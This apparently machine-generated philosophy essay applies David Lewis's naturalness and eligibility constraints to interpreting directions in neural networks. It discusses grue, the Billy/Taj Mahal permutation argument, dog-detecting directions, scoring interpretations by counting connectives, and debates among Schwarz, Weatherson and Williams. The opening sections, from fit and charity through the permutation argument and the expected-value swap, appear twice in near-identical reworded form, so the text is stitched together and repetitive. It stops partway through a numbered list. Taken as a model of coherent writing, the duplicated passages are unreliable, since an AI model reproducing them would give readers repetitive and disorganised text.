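# Naturalness and eligibility constraints on interpreting the concepts of neural networks

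## Why does interpretation need more than fit and charity?

An eligibility constraint is a rule for working out what a word, thought or other representation is about. Other things being equal, it favours contents that mark a real similarity among things, such as being green or having a certain electric charge, over contents whose instances have little in common. David Lewis proposed the constraint in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) to fix a problem in a general theory of mind and meaning. The same problem now arises when researchers look inside artificial neural networks to try to establish which concepts the networks use.

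Interpretationism is the view that a system has the beliefs, desires and concepts that the best overall interpretation assigns to it. Donald Davidson set out a version called "radical interpretation" in 1973, and Lewis responded a year later with an imaginary subject called Karl. The interpreter knows everything about Karl as a physical system but nothing about his mind, and must work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, adds a third project, "computational interpretation", which starts from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs and outputs. Researchers have nearly all of this information for a network, whereas Karl remained a thought experiment because nobody has that much information about a brain.

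Interpretationists hold that the best interpretation of Karl makes it true that he believes or wants something, so their view depends heavily on what makes an interpretation best. One standard is fit, which is how well an interpretation matches the data it must account for, such as use, behaviour or activations. If a state of Karl's is an intention to raise his hand, it should typically cause his hand to go up. If round things in front of his eyes typically cause a state, that state is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round.

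The other standard is charity, the rule that a good interpretation makes the system largely right or reasonable. Being right and being reasonable can differ, since someone who has lived among convincing fakes will have many false but reasonable beliefs. Lewis preferred the kind of charity that allows for such beliefs. Williams (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, goes further and identifies the correct interpretation of beliefs and desires with the one that makes the agent most rational.

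### Too many properties

An interpreter also needs contents to assign, and there are enormously many candidates. Lewis used "property" in a liberal sense, in which any set of things counts as a property, however miscellaneous, and having the property is just belonging to the set. Ten objects already form 1,024 sets. Lewis also included merely possible objects, so any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, however alike or unlike they are.

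We still have reason to use the word liberally, because people say true things about odd properties, and a theory of meaning has to give the words for those properties something to stand for.

The most famous odd property is grue, which Nelson Goodman invented. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future time *t*, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before *t*. If a gemologist has examined many emeralds before *t* and found each one green, then each was also grue, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains. These observations seem to support the prediction that the next emerald, if first examined after *t*, will be green. By the same reasoning, they also support the prediction that it will be grue, which in this case means blue.

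Goodman argued that grue can't be disqualified just because its definition mentions a time. He defined "bleen" as the reverse (blue if examined before *t*, otherwise green) and imagined people who grow up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words. The two vocabularies are formally symmetrical, because these people would have to define green as "grue if examined before *t*, otherwise bleen", and to them green would be the property whose definition mentions a time.

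Goodman's puzzle was about prediction, but it also applies to interpretation. Before *t*, everything a speaker has called "green" was both green and grue. Interpreting the word as meaning grue therefore fits the speaker's past use just as well as interpreting it as meaning green, and makes the speaker right just as often.

### The permutation argument

Grue-like contents agree on past cases but differ on later ones. A second construction yields interpretations that agree on every case. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, gives a short version using a language with two names, "Billy" and "the Taj Mahal", and one predicate, "sings". Billy sings and the Taj Mahal does not.

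If an interpreter takes "Billy" to refer to the Taj Mahal and changes nothing else, "Billy sings" comes out false, even though the speakers accept it and have good reason to. Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, points out that simple mistakes like this are easy to exclude. A mistake is harder to exclude when a second one cancels its effect.

Suppose that Billy and the Taj Mahal are each other's images and that everything else is its own image. On the twisted interpretation, a name refers to the image of its ordinary referent, and "sings" applies to exactly the images of things that sing. So "sings" now applies to the Taj Mahal and to every singer except Billy.

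| Sentence | Ordinary interpretation | Twisted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Billy sings | True | True: "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal, the image of a singer |
| The Taj Mahal sings | False | False: "the Taj Mahal" refers to Billy, the image of a non-singer |
| Billy does not sing | False | False: it negates a true sentence |
| Billy sings and the Taj Mahal does not | True | True: both halves are true |
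| Something sings | True | True: the Taj Mahal falls under the predicate |
| Everything sings | False | False: Billy does not |

In the general proof, φ is the function that sends each thing to its image, *a* is the ordinary referent of a name, and *f* is the function that returns "true" for exactly the things to which the predicate ordinarily applies. The twisted referent is φ(*a*), and the twisted predicate undoes φ and then applies *f*. The sentence's value is therefore *f*(φ⁻¹(φ(*a*))), which equals *f*(*a*), its original value. The values of longer sentences depend on those of the short ones, so they stay the same too. The proof uses no fact about Billy or the Taj Mahal, so it works for any one-to-one reshuffling of everything there is.

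Waiting for the facts to change doesn't help either. If Billy stopped singing, "Billy sings" would become false on the ordinary interpretation. It would also become false on the twisted one, because the Taj Mahal would no longer be the image of a singer. So an interpreter who wants the speakers to be largely right has no reason to prefer either interpretation.

Davidson accepted the conclusion that there is no fact of the matter about what a name refers to. Lewis and Williams find that intolerable. An obvious alternative is to tie each name to its bearer by a causal link, since Billy, not the Taj Mahal, was there when people started using the name. Williams agrees that a causal theory of reference would escape the argument, but such a theory is hard to extend beyond names for medium-sized objects to numbers, unobservable things, and words like "every" and "very".

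Lewis makes a parallel argument about thought rather than language. An interpretation gives the subject a probability and a value for each way the world might be, and it fits if the subject always does what has the highest expected value given the evidence. Suppose two possible worlds are alike in everything the subject will ever perceive or do, but a distant country is at peace in one and on fire in the other. A sensible interpretation might give peace a probability of 0.9 and a value of 10, and fire a probability of 0.1 and a value of 0, which together contribute 9 to the expected value. If the two pairs of numbers are swapped, the new interpretation has the subject expecting and wanting the fire, but the contribution is still 9, so the same behaviour is rational.

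The demand for reasonableness looks more useful, since it is hardly reasonable to expect and desire a distant fire for no reason. I think this demand does exclude the swap, but not by itself.

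## Why does interpretation need more than fit and charity?

An eligibility constraint is a rule for working out what a word, thought or other representation is about. Other things being equal, it favours contents that mark a real similarity among things, such as being green or having a certain electric charge, over contents whose instances have little in common. David Lewis proposed the constraint in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) to repair a fault in a general theory of mind and meaning. The same fault affects newer work in which researchers look inside artificial neural networks to try to establish which concepts the networks use.

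Interpretationism is the view that a system has the beliefs, desires and concepts that the best overall interpretation assigns to it. Donald Davidson set out a version called "radical interpretation" in 1973, and Lewis answered a year later with an imaginary subject called Karl. The interpreter knows everything about Karl as a physical system and nothing about his mind, and has to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) adds a third project, "computational interpretation", which starts from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs and outputs. Karl was only ever a thought experiment because nobody has that much information about a brain, but researchers have nearly all the corresponding information about a network.

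Interpretationists hold that the best interpretation of Karl is what makes it true that he believes this or wants that, so their view depends heavily on what "best" means. One standard is fit, which is how well an interpretation matches the data it must account for, such as use, behaviour or activations. If some state of Karl's is an intention to raise his hand, it should typically cause his hand to go up. If round things in front of his eyes typically cause a state, that state is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round.

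The other standard is charity, the rule that a good interpretation makes the system largely right or reasonable. These can differ, since someone who has lived among convincing fakes will have many false beliefs that were reasonable to form. Lewis preferred the kind of charity that allows for such beliefs. Williams (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, holds that the correct interpretation of an agent's beliefs and desires is the one that makes the agent most rational.

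### Too many properties

An interpreter also needs contents to assign, and there are an enormous number of candidates. Lewis used "property" so broadly that any set of things counts as one, however miscellaneous, and a thing has the property just by belonging to the set. Ten objects form 1,024 different sets. Lewis also included merely possible objects, so any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, whether or not they are alike.

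People talk about odd properties and say true things about them, so a theory of meaning has to give the words for them something to stand for. This is a reason to keep using the word "property" liberally, even though there may seem to be a good reason to restrict it.

The most famous odd property is grue, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented. For some future time *t*, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before *t*, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before *t*. Before *t*, a gemologist might examine many emeralds and find each one green. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, whenever the gemologist writes "this emerald is green", it is equally true that "this emerald is grue". The statements about green seem to support the prediction that an emerald first examined after *t* will be green. By the same reasoning, the statements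 about grue support the prediction that it will be grue, and therefore blue.

Grue is not disqualified by the mention of a time in its definition, because green's definition would also mention one in a language whose basic colour words were "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before *t*, otherwise green). Speakers of that language would have to define green as "grue if examined before *t*, otherwise bleen", so the two vocabularies are formally symmetrical.

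Goodman's puzzle about prediction also applies to interpretation. Everything a speaker examined before *t* and correctly called "green" was both green and grue. An interpreter who takes the word to mean grue therefore matches the record of use exactly as well as one who takes it to mean green, and makes the speaker right exactly as often.

### The permutation argument

Green and grue agree on past cases but differ on later ones. A second construction yields interpretations that agree in every case. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, gives a short version using a language with two names, "Billy" and "the Taj Mahal", and one predicate, "sings". Billy sings and the Taj Mahal does not.

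Suppose an interpreter takes "Billy" to refer to the Taj Mahal and changes nothing else. "Billy sings" is then false, although the speakers accept it with good reason. Williams points out in *Davidson on reference* (2012) that simple mistakes like this are easy to exclude. They are harder to exclude when a second mistake cancels the first.

Suppose Billy and the Taj Mahal are each other's images, and everything else is its own image. On the twisted interpretation, a name refers to the image of its ordinary referent, and "sings" applies to exactly the images of things that sing. So "sings" applies to the Taj Mahal instead of Billy, and it still applies to all the other singers.

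| Sentence | Ordinary interpretation | Twisted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Billy sings | True | True: "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal, the image of a singer |
| The Taj Mahal sings | False | False: "the Taj Mahal" refers to Billy, the image of a non-singer |
| Billy does not sing | False | False: it negates a true sentence |
| Billy sings and the Taj Mahal does not | True | True: both halves are true |
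| Something sings | True | True: the Taj Mahal falls under the predicate |
| Everything sings | False | False: Billy does not fall under it |

To prove this in general, let φ be the function that sends each thing to its image, *a* the ordinary referent of a name, and *f* the function that returns "true" for exactly the things to which the predicate ordinarily applies. The twisted referent is φ(*a*), and the twisted predicate first undoes φ and then applies *f*. The reinterpreted sentence therefore has the value *f*(φ⁻¹(φ(*a*))) = *f*(*a*), the same as before. Longer sentences get their values from the short ones in the usual way, so their values don't change either. The proof uses no facts about Billy or the Taj Mahal, so it works for any one-to-one reshuffling of everything there is.

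The two interpretations would still agree on which sentences are true if the facts changed. If Billy stopped singing, "Billy sings" would become false on both the ordinary interpretation and the twisted one, because the Taj Mahal would no longer be the image of a singer. An interpreter who wants the speakers to be largely right therefore has no reason to prefer either.

Davidson accepted the conclusion that there is no fact of the matter about what a name refers to, but Lewis and Williams reject it. An obvious alternative is to tie each name to its bearer by a causal link, since Billy, not the Taj Mahal, was there when people started using his name. Williams agrees that a causal theory of reference would escape the argument. But such a theory is hard to extend beyond names for medium-sized objects to numbers, unobservable things and connectives like "and".

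Lewis makes a parallel argument about thought that doesn't involve words. An interpretation gives the subject a probability and a value for each way the world might be, and it fits if the subject always does what has the highest expected value on the evidence. Suppose two possible worlds are alike in everything the subject will ever perceive or do, but a distant country is at peace in one and on fire in the other. A sensible interpretation might give peace a probability of 0.9 and a value of 10, and fire a probability of 0.1 and a value of 0, so that together they contribute 9 to the expected value. If the two pairs of numbers are swapped, the subject expects and wants the fire, but the contribution is still 9, so any behaviour that was rational before the swap is still rational.

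An interpreter who asks only for truth cannot exclude the twisted interpretations. Charity of the second kind, which asks for reasonableness, does exclude the swap, but only by relying on a ranking of properties. It is hardly reasonable to expect a distant fire on no evidence, let alone to want one. But a reasonable expectation is largely one that extends observed patterns to unobserved cases, and grue shows that we cannot extend a pattern until we settle which properties count. Lewis counts the preference for green over grue as part of charity, properly understood.

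In *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, Chalmers doubts that charity has to rule out the permuted interpretations. He argues that if the contents of perception are already fixed, thoughts can inherit their contents from perception, which rules out most of the permutations.

### A direction that is active on pictures of dogs

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", through a series of layers. Each layer has many simple units, each of which computes a number, its activation, from the numbers in earlier layers. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the outputs are mostly right on a large collection of examples.

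A layer of 500 units yields 500 numbers for each picture, which can be treated as a point in a 500-dimensional space. A direction is a line in that space, which *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes as a linear combination of the neurons in a layer. To measure how active a direction is, one multiplies each unit's activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If two units have activations of 3 and 1, and weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the direction's activation is 2.6. Researchers work with directions because single units often respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* describes one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

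One way to find a direction is to train a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen property from the activations. Chalmers gives the example of a classifier that learns to distinguish the activity produced by pictures of cats from that produced by other pictures. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) lists other sources of directions, including sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. All of these methods identify a vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, but they do not determine its content, which is what the state represents.

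Suppose, then, that researchers find a direction in an image classifier that is strongly active on pictures of dogs and on hardly anything else. Here are three candidates for its content:

- dog
- dog-like texture, meaning the look of a dog's coat at close range
- dog if photographed before 1 January 2030, otherwise cat

The training pictures may not separate them. If every dog in the collection had a typical coat, if nothing else did, and if all the pictures date from before 2030, then the three contents apply to exactly the same pictures. They come apart on new ones. If the direction goes on tracking its content, this is what each candidate leads one to expect:

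| New picture | Dog | Dog-like texture | Dog before 2030, otherwise cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shorn dog, 2027 | Active | Inactive | Active |
| A rug with a dog-like pile, 2027 | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| An ordinary dog, 2031 | Active | Active | Inactive |
| An ordinary cat, 2031 | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

Someone who relies on the classifier to find lost dogs needs to know which column to use.

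Labels often rest on little evidence. In an annotation prompt from *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a language model receives the nine images that most activate a unit and has to describe in one sentence what the unit detects. The sample answer is "white and brown dogs", but nine pictures of such dogs are equally good evidence that the unit detects a certain pattern of white and brown fur.

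*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) contains a real case of the same confusion, in which a unit that is active on rice is also active on the similarly coloured background of some shelves. The paper's remedy is to pick example images in which the active patches line up with one coherent region. This gives tidier labels, but it also discards some of the images that would show whether the unit detects rice or just its colour.

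Olah and colleagues noted in 2020 that people lacked clear language for the difference between "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" and an object detector. Experimenters can at least build images that distinguish the two. Geirhos and colleagues, for example, combined the shape of one kind of object with the texture of another, and found that standard image classifiers mostly classified the images by texture, while people classified them by shape.

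That result now looks doubtful. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one cue at a time from ordinary pictures. A standard classifier, ResNet50, kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture away. It kept only 28% when they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the squares, which destroys local shape and preserves texture. If the classifier relied mainly on texture, we would expect roughly the opposite. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that the original pictures were also flawed, because traces of shape survive in what should be pure texture.

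These experiments measure the accuracy of whole classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence of what a single direction represents. The answer also varies with the subject matter. Burgert and colleagues found that models for satellite images rely more on texture, and models for medical images more on colour. Still, better pictures can help to determine whether a direction represents dogs or dog-like texture.

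The third candidate is harder to rule out. It may seem absurd, but some people are tempted to credit networks with alien and massively disjunctive contents, according to *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which itself rejects the idea and looks for content in the network's surroundings. One objection is that the classifier receives pixels and no date, so the direction will surely be active on an ordinary dog in 2031. That is a good prediction about activity, but on the third reading it only means that the network will start to make mistakes in 2030. Charity seems to count against this reading, because it turns so many correct answers into errors.

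The permutation argument removes even that advantage. If there are equally many dog and cat photographs from 2030 onwards, we can pair each of these dog photographs with one of the cat photographs and let every other photograph be its own partner. We can then reinterpret the network so that its response to a picture is about that picture's partner. When a dog photograph from 2031 activates the direction, the network represents the partner as showing a dog if taken before 2030 and a cat otherwise. The partner is a cat photograph from 2030 or later, so the representation is correct. The network is correct about exactly as many pictures under this reading as under the ordinary one, so a preference for *dog* must rest on something other than the number of correct answers. Lewis used naturalness to justify such preferences.

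## How did Lewis use naturalness to choose among interpretations?

A property is natural, in Lewis's sense, if sharing it makes things alike and helps to explain what they cause. Sharing a gerrymandered property like grue does neither. Lewis used naturalness to choose between interpretations that fit equally well, and a large advantage in naturalness can also make up for a slightly worse fit.

### Degrees of naturalness

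Perfectly natural properties rank highest, and Lewis expected physics to discover them. His example is the surprising finding that neutrinos are not all alike. Physicists had found a natural property that some neutrinos have and others lack. A difference in just any property would not have been surprising, because if every set of things is a property, any two neutrinos trivially have different properties.

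Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, gives mass, charge, and the "colour" and "flavour" of quarks as likely examples of perfectly natural properties. These are poor candidates for the meanings of most words, since people talked about cats and sticks long before anyone had a word for quark colour. Lewis therefore made naturalness a matter of degree. Silver things form a more natural class than metal things, followed by green things and then grue things, which are still far more natural than most sets. A property is less natural the longer the chain of definitions needed to reach it from the perfectly natural properties.

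Lewis never worked out how to measure these chains. In a letter quoted in *Lewis on magnetism* (Schwarz 2019), he admitted that he had no theory of the simplicity of definitions. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (Williams 2011) measures a property's degree of naturalness by the length of its shortest definition in a "canonical" language. This language contains some logical vocabulary, such as "and", "not" and "all", and a predicate for each perfectly natural property.

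Williams suggests counting connectives (words like "and" and "not") as a toy measure of length. If having positive charge and having a mass of one kilogram are both perfectly natural, each has degree 0, and the property of having both has degree 1. A higher degree means a less natural property.

### Scoring a whole interpretation

An interpretation assigns contents to many words at once, so Lewis needs a score for the whole assignment. Williams proposes adding up the degrees of naturalness of all the contents. Ranking properties by naturalness would not be enough. Suppose three interpretations differ over "rock", "tree" and "human". The first might assign more natural contents than the second to two of the words, the second might assign more natural contents than the third to two, and the third might assign more natural contents than the first to two. A ranking alone would then leave none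 of the three as the best, because there would be no numbers to add.

Here is an example with invented numbers. We want to interpret two words that a community uses, "green" and "gold", and we have a record of 100 sentences that its members accept. All the sentences are about things that someone examined before Goodman's time *t*. The shortest definitions of green and blue have 40 connectives each, and the shortest definition of "someone examines it before *t*" has 30. The definition of grue uses the definitions of green and blue once each, the definition about examination twice, and four connectives to join them, for a total of 144 connectives.

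Gold is a chemical element, and its definition has 20 connectives. In three of the sentences, the speakers called a lump of pyrite "gold" because the light was poor. An interpreter could avoid attributing these mistakes to them by taking the word to mean "gold, or pyrite seen in poor light", which has a degree of 85. Suppose each accepted sentence that comes out false counts as much as ten connectives.

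| "Green" means | "Gold" means | Connectives | False sentences | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | gold | 60 | 3 | 90 |
| grue | gold | 164 | 3 | 194 |
| green | gold, or pyrite seen in poor light | 125 | 0 | 125 |
| positively charged | gold | 20 | 45 | 470 |

Green and grue fit equally well, so green wins because it is more natural. The ordinary interpretation also beats the one that fits perfectly, which seems right, since people do make mistakes, such as taking pyrite for gold. The last row shows why our words don't all stand for properties from physics. Positive charge is as natural as any property, but if "green" meant positive charge, far too many sentences would be false.

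The result depends on how many connectives one false sentence counts for. If it counts for 22 or more, the pyrite interpretation would be the better one. Lewis gave no number. He said that the terms of trade are vague, and he accepted that this makes reference somewhat indeterminate. So his theory rules out wild interpretations much more clearly than it decides between close rivals.

An unnatural content can still be the correct interpretation if use favours it strongly enough, which is why the word "grue" does mean grue. Lewis illustrates this with Saul Kripke's example of "quaddition", which is just like addition for small numbers but gives the answer 5 if any of the numbers exceeds a certain bound. If someone has only ever added small numbers, their behaviour fits both operations equally well. Lewis thinks that this person nevertheless intends to add, because quaddition takes an extra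 "or" to define, so addition is the default interpretation. To intend to quadd, they would have to do something that fits addition badly, such as resolving to take up quaddition tomorrow to tease philosophers.

### What a twist costs

The permutation argument produces twisted interpretations that fit exactly as well as the ordinary one, so only eligibility can exclude them. On a twisted interpretation, "sings" applies to whatever the permutation substitutes for things that sing. If the shortest definition of singing has *n* symbols, we can define the twisted content by adding a symbol for the permutation, which makes at least *n* + 1. Williams points out that this is the only method we have that works for every predicate and every permutation. The definition will usually be much longer. For example, the canonical language has no symbol for swapping Billy with the Taj Mahal, so the definition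 would have to specify in physical terms which two things change places.

Williams warns that this does not prove the ordinary interpretation safe, because a twisted content might also have a short definition that doesn't rely on the ordinary content. The complex numbers are a possible case, because every truth of their arithmetic remains true if we swap *i* and −*i* throughout, and neither number seems simpler than the other. Indeterminacy in such a specialized area of mathematics may be harmless. Elsewhere, the argument leaves anyone who defends a twisted interpretation with the burden of finding a short definition for it.

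### Why the constraint is not "just more theory"

Lewis wrote *Putnam's Paradox* in response to Hilary Putnam, who had argued that an ideal scientific theory could not be false. If a theory is consistent and the world contains enough things, some assignment of referents will make it true, and Putnam saw nothing that could disqualify that assignment. He argued that any further constraint would be just more theory, and that its own words, such as "natural" and "eligible", would be as open to reinterpretation as all the others.

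Lewis replied that Putnam had misunderstood what a constraint is. The referents must actually be eligible, and it isn't enough for our sentences about eligibility to come out true. The constraint would hold even if nobody had ever thought of it.

In *New Work*, Lewis adds that the content of a thought is just whatever a high-scoring interpretation assigns to it, and that naturalness is part of the score. It would therefore also be a mistake to treat the constraint as a psychological discovery, found by working out what people think about without using naturalness and then observing that they mostly think about natural properties.

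### Eligibility as simplicity

Williams argues that Lewis's naturalness constraint follows from an account of simplicity that Lewis already needed for the laws of nature. The constraint may otherwise seem ad hoc, because it appears just when his theory needs rescuing.

On Lewis's account, a law is a regularity that belongs to the best system, which is the body of truths with the best balance of simplicity and information. Williams illustrates the role of simplicity with a supposed law about what atoms would do if they travelled faster than light. No atom ever does, so the facts are compatible with both this law and its negation. The only reason to leave the law out is that the system is simpler without it.

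But a theory's simplicity depends on the vocabulary used to state it, as Lewis shows. For any theory *T*, however complicated, we can introduce a predicate *F* for the property of being such that *T* holds. If *T* is true then everything is *F*, and otherwise nothing is. The single axiom "everything is *F*" therefore contains as much information as the whole of *T*. If that axiom counted as simple, the best system could include every truth without becoming less simple, and every accidental regularity would be a law. Lewis therefore allows the axioms to use only predicates for perfectly natural properties. A system that uses *F* must then replace it with a definition, and the obvious definition is *T* written out in full.

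We can measure the simplicity of a theory of meaning in the same way. One of its axioms might be that "is a dog" applies to a thing if and only if the thing is a dog. We replace the final "is a dog" with its definition in the canonical language, and do the same for the other axioms. Apart from a constant, each axiom is then as long as the definition of the content it assigns, and the length of the whole theory is the sum of these lengths, which is the same sum as the eligibility score. An interpreter who prefers green to grue is therefore choosing the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well, as any scientist would.

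The argument also helps with an older problem. In 1975, before he used natural properties, Lewis held that the correct grammar for a language is the best one by our usual standards. He worried that this made the meanings of words no more objective than those standards. If simplicity depends on natural properties, much of that worry goes away. In *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, Williams also notes that the account explains why linguists are right to look for simple theories, since being part of the best theory makes a claim about meaning true.

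This assumes that ordinary properties have finite definitions in the language of physics. Nobody has written such a definition for a shoe, for example, and Williams doubts that the physics-based measure gives the right results.

### Newton's "mass"

A reference magnet is a candidate content that is chosen over a rival when use alone does not decide between them. Williams's example is the word "mass" as physicists used it before the twentieth century. Physicists now distinguish an object's rest mass, which is the same for every observer, from its relativistic mass, which also includes its kinetic energy and so increases with its speed. Newton's use of the word fits both. Even for the Earth, which moves around the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, the two quantities differ by only about five parts in a billion.

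Today "mass" usually means rest mass. If we say that Newton had a theory of mass, we seem to imply that he meant rest mass, although his use of the word didn't settle whether he meant that or relativistic mass. Lewis's score could explain this, because the definition of relativistic mass builds on that of rest mass.

I don't put much weight on the example, though, because it is not clear that Newton's word referred to one quantity rather than the other. The philosopher Hartry Field, who introduced the example, concluded that the word was indeterminate between the two, and Lewis cites it in *Putnam's Paradox* as a case of moderate indeterminacy. Even if the word did refer to rest mass, naturalness may not be the reason. Williams points out that a causal theory of reference would predict the same result if rest mass has effects and the combined quantity does not.

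### Words or thoughts?

Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, and Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, argue that Lewis used naturalness to settle the contents of people's beliefs, desires and expectations, rather than applying it directly to the meanings of words. He thought language depends on conventions. Members of a community try to utter "it's raining" only when they believe it is raining, and they expect the same of each other. What the sentence means therefore depends on what they believe, want and expect.

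Schwarz gives the example of Mary, who orders a mushroom soup. We would normally say that she wants an ordinary one. But her behaviour also fits another interpretation, on which she wants a mushroom soup that turns into a kangaroo when unobserved, and believes that she has received one. Nothing she sees will count against this belief. If she tells us that she wants ordinary mushroom soup, she may think that "ordinary mushroom soup" means the kind that turns into a kangaroo. Lewis's version of charity excludes this interpretation because it gives her a much less natural desire. Once we know what Mary and her neighbours want and believe, their conventions determine what "mushroom soup" means, so we need no separate rule about words.

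Lewis's texts mostly support this reading. In *Putnam's Paradox*, he says that it would be better to start with attitudes, such as beliefs and desires, and that he discusses language only to meet Putnam on Putnam's terms. In *New Work*, he applies naturalness to words for a few pages, then sets language aside and starts again with thought. Schwarz (2014) concludes in *Against magnetism* that there is no evidence Lewis ever endorsed a direct rule for words.

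Janssen-Lauret and MacBride (2019), in *Lewis's Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism*, disagree with the view that naturalness affects what words mean only indirectly, by way of thought. They cite Lewis's letters, including one from 2001 in which he wrote that fairly determinate content of thought or language requires reference magnetism. Schwarz replies in *Lewis on magnetism* that an indirect influence would be enough to make Lewis's statement true. He finds stronger evidence against his view in a footnote to Lewis's later paper *Many, but Almost One*, where Lewis describes some things as more eligible by nature than others to be "referents or objects of thought". I still think the indirect reading is probably right, because it explains why Lewis qualified his remarks about words in both of the main papers and agrees with what he wrote about language over several decades.

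If naturalness applies directly to vehicles, researchers can take a single direction in a neural network and score its candidate contents one by one. If it applies only through what is reasonable to believe and want, they first have to interpret the whole network as something with beliefs and desires that can be reasonable.

### "Use plus naturalness"

Many philosophers sum up Lewis's theory by saying that a word means the most natural property that is more or less consistent with its use. Weatherson thinks this is false as a general theory but useful as a heuristic. When we ask whether "green" means green or grue, we normally take the rest of the language for granted. We know which things speakers call "green" and what hearers then expect those things to be like. Given all that, choosing the most natural candidate works well.

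Weatherson objects to the general theory with a dilemma about what counts as use. Suppose O'Leary says "The beer is in the fridge" and Daniels walks to the fridge. On one bizarre interpretation, O'Leary's sentence is about a complicated mathematical structure, chosen so that all the sentences people accept are true of it. If use includes only the observable circumstances in which people utter sentences, adding naturalness may not exclude this interpretation, because some mathematical properties are very natural.

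Daniels's walk to the fridge excludes the interpretation on which the sentence states a truth about a mathematical structure, since such a truth would give him no reason to go there. But to explain the walk, we have to count what Daniels wants and what he comes to believe as part of the sentence's use. Naturalness has already helped to determine these attitudes, so it is part of use and doesn't need to be added separately.

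Schwarz has another objection to a direct rule for words. Suppose he introduces the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. Members of the administration alone are a far more natural class, so under the rule the word might mean only them without anyone knowing it. Lewis could answer that an explicit definition is strong evidence of use, as it is when someone resolves to quadd. Whether it is strong enough depends on how much weight naturalness has relative to use, which Lewis left vague. The problem doesn't arise if meaning depends on people's intentions and expectations, because then a word that everyone knowingly uses for one thing can't secretly mean another.

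### Could Lewis do without naturalness?

Schwarz goes further and argues that Lewis could drop naturalness from his theory of thought too, losing little, because he needs other principles of charity anyway. We could interpret Mary as wanting a saucer of mud and believing that ordering soup is the way to get one. Mud is hardly less natural than soup, so the principle that excludes this interpretation is that people don't have a basic desire for mud. Wanting a soup that turns into a kangaroo is even more unusual, so a similar principle should exclude that interpretation too. Many particular principles about what people want and believe could replace a general rule about naturalness.

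I doubt this removes the problem. As Weatherson argues, Goodman's puzzle means that everyone needs to treat some properties as better than others for drawing conclusions from experience. Otherwise no observation would support any prediction over its rivals. Schwarz's principles seem to rely on such a preference case by case. They also come from our knowledge of people, so they would be little help in interpreting something that isn't a person.

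However, the properties we need for this purpose may not be the ones physics discovers. Weatherson distinguishes metaphysical naturalness, which is about resemblance and laws, from epistemic naturalness, which is about what observed cases give us reason to expect of unobserved ones. Green is not very natural metaphysically, but we can easily generalise about it. Being an electron is highly natural metaphysically, but someone who didn't know it was natural would have little reason to generalise from one electron to the next.

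The two kinds of naturalness differ most clearly in beliefs about the whole world. One property is being in a world where all emeralds are green, and another is being in a world where all emeralds are grue. Everything in such a world has the property, however different the things are, so neither property marks a real similarity. But it takes far more evidence to make it reasonable to believe that one is in the grue world.

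Weatherson concludes that epistemic rather than metaphysical naturalness matters to content, because Lewis's principle of charity is about what is reasonable to believe. This conflicts with Williams's argument from simplicity, which relies on metaphysical naturalness. Lewis did not distinguish the two kinds and used one ranking, based on physics, for both.

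## Does naturalness grounded in physics pick out the right contents?

Lewis's ranking starts from the properties of fundamental physics and ranks other properties by the length of their definitions in those terms. It places green above grue only if words like "green" have finite definitions in physical terms and bizarre contents have longer ones, and both assumptions are doubtful.

### Defining a shoe

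Some physical definitions are easy to begin. In *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, Drobňák (2021) borrows a definition of a hydrogen atom as an electron orbiting a proton. If we replace "proton" with a definition in terms of quarks, we are close to what Lewis wanted. Defining a water molecule requires the hydrogen definition twice, a definition of oxygen, and a description of the bonds. Drobňák assumes that we could in principle continue this way up to wood and human beings.

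Shoes are harder to define in physical terms. People make them from leather, wood, rubber and many other materials, and there is no obvious limit to the arrangements of particles that would count. These arrangements are alike mainly in what people make them for, so a physical definition of a shoe would have to include a physical definition of making something for a purpose.

If the only alternative is to list every possible arrangement, the definition may be infinitely long. The same could be true of being human or being green. Adding up infinite lengths would give every interpretation of a language the same infinite score, so the score could not favour green over grue. We could still say that grue is less natural because its definition contains the definition of green. But we would be comparing properties in pairs, with no numbers to add up, which causes trouble when we compare whole interpretations.

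### A model built from numbers

Suppose that every everyday property does have a finite definition. The twisted interpretations in the permutation argument start from the ordinary interpretation and add a reshuffling, so Lewis could expect them to be longer than the ordinary one. In *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, Williams constructs a bizarre interpretation that doesn't start from the ordinary one. The construction relies on the logician Leon Henkin's theorem, published in 1949, that every consistent theory has a model. A theory here is a set of sentences, and a model of it is an interpretation on which all of them are true.

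Williams illustrates the proof with a theory that contains only two sentences, "Something is a dog" and "Something is not a dog". We can build a model of it in four steps:

1. Introduce a name for each thing that the theory requires to exist. We add "Fido is a dog" and "Betsy is not a dog".
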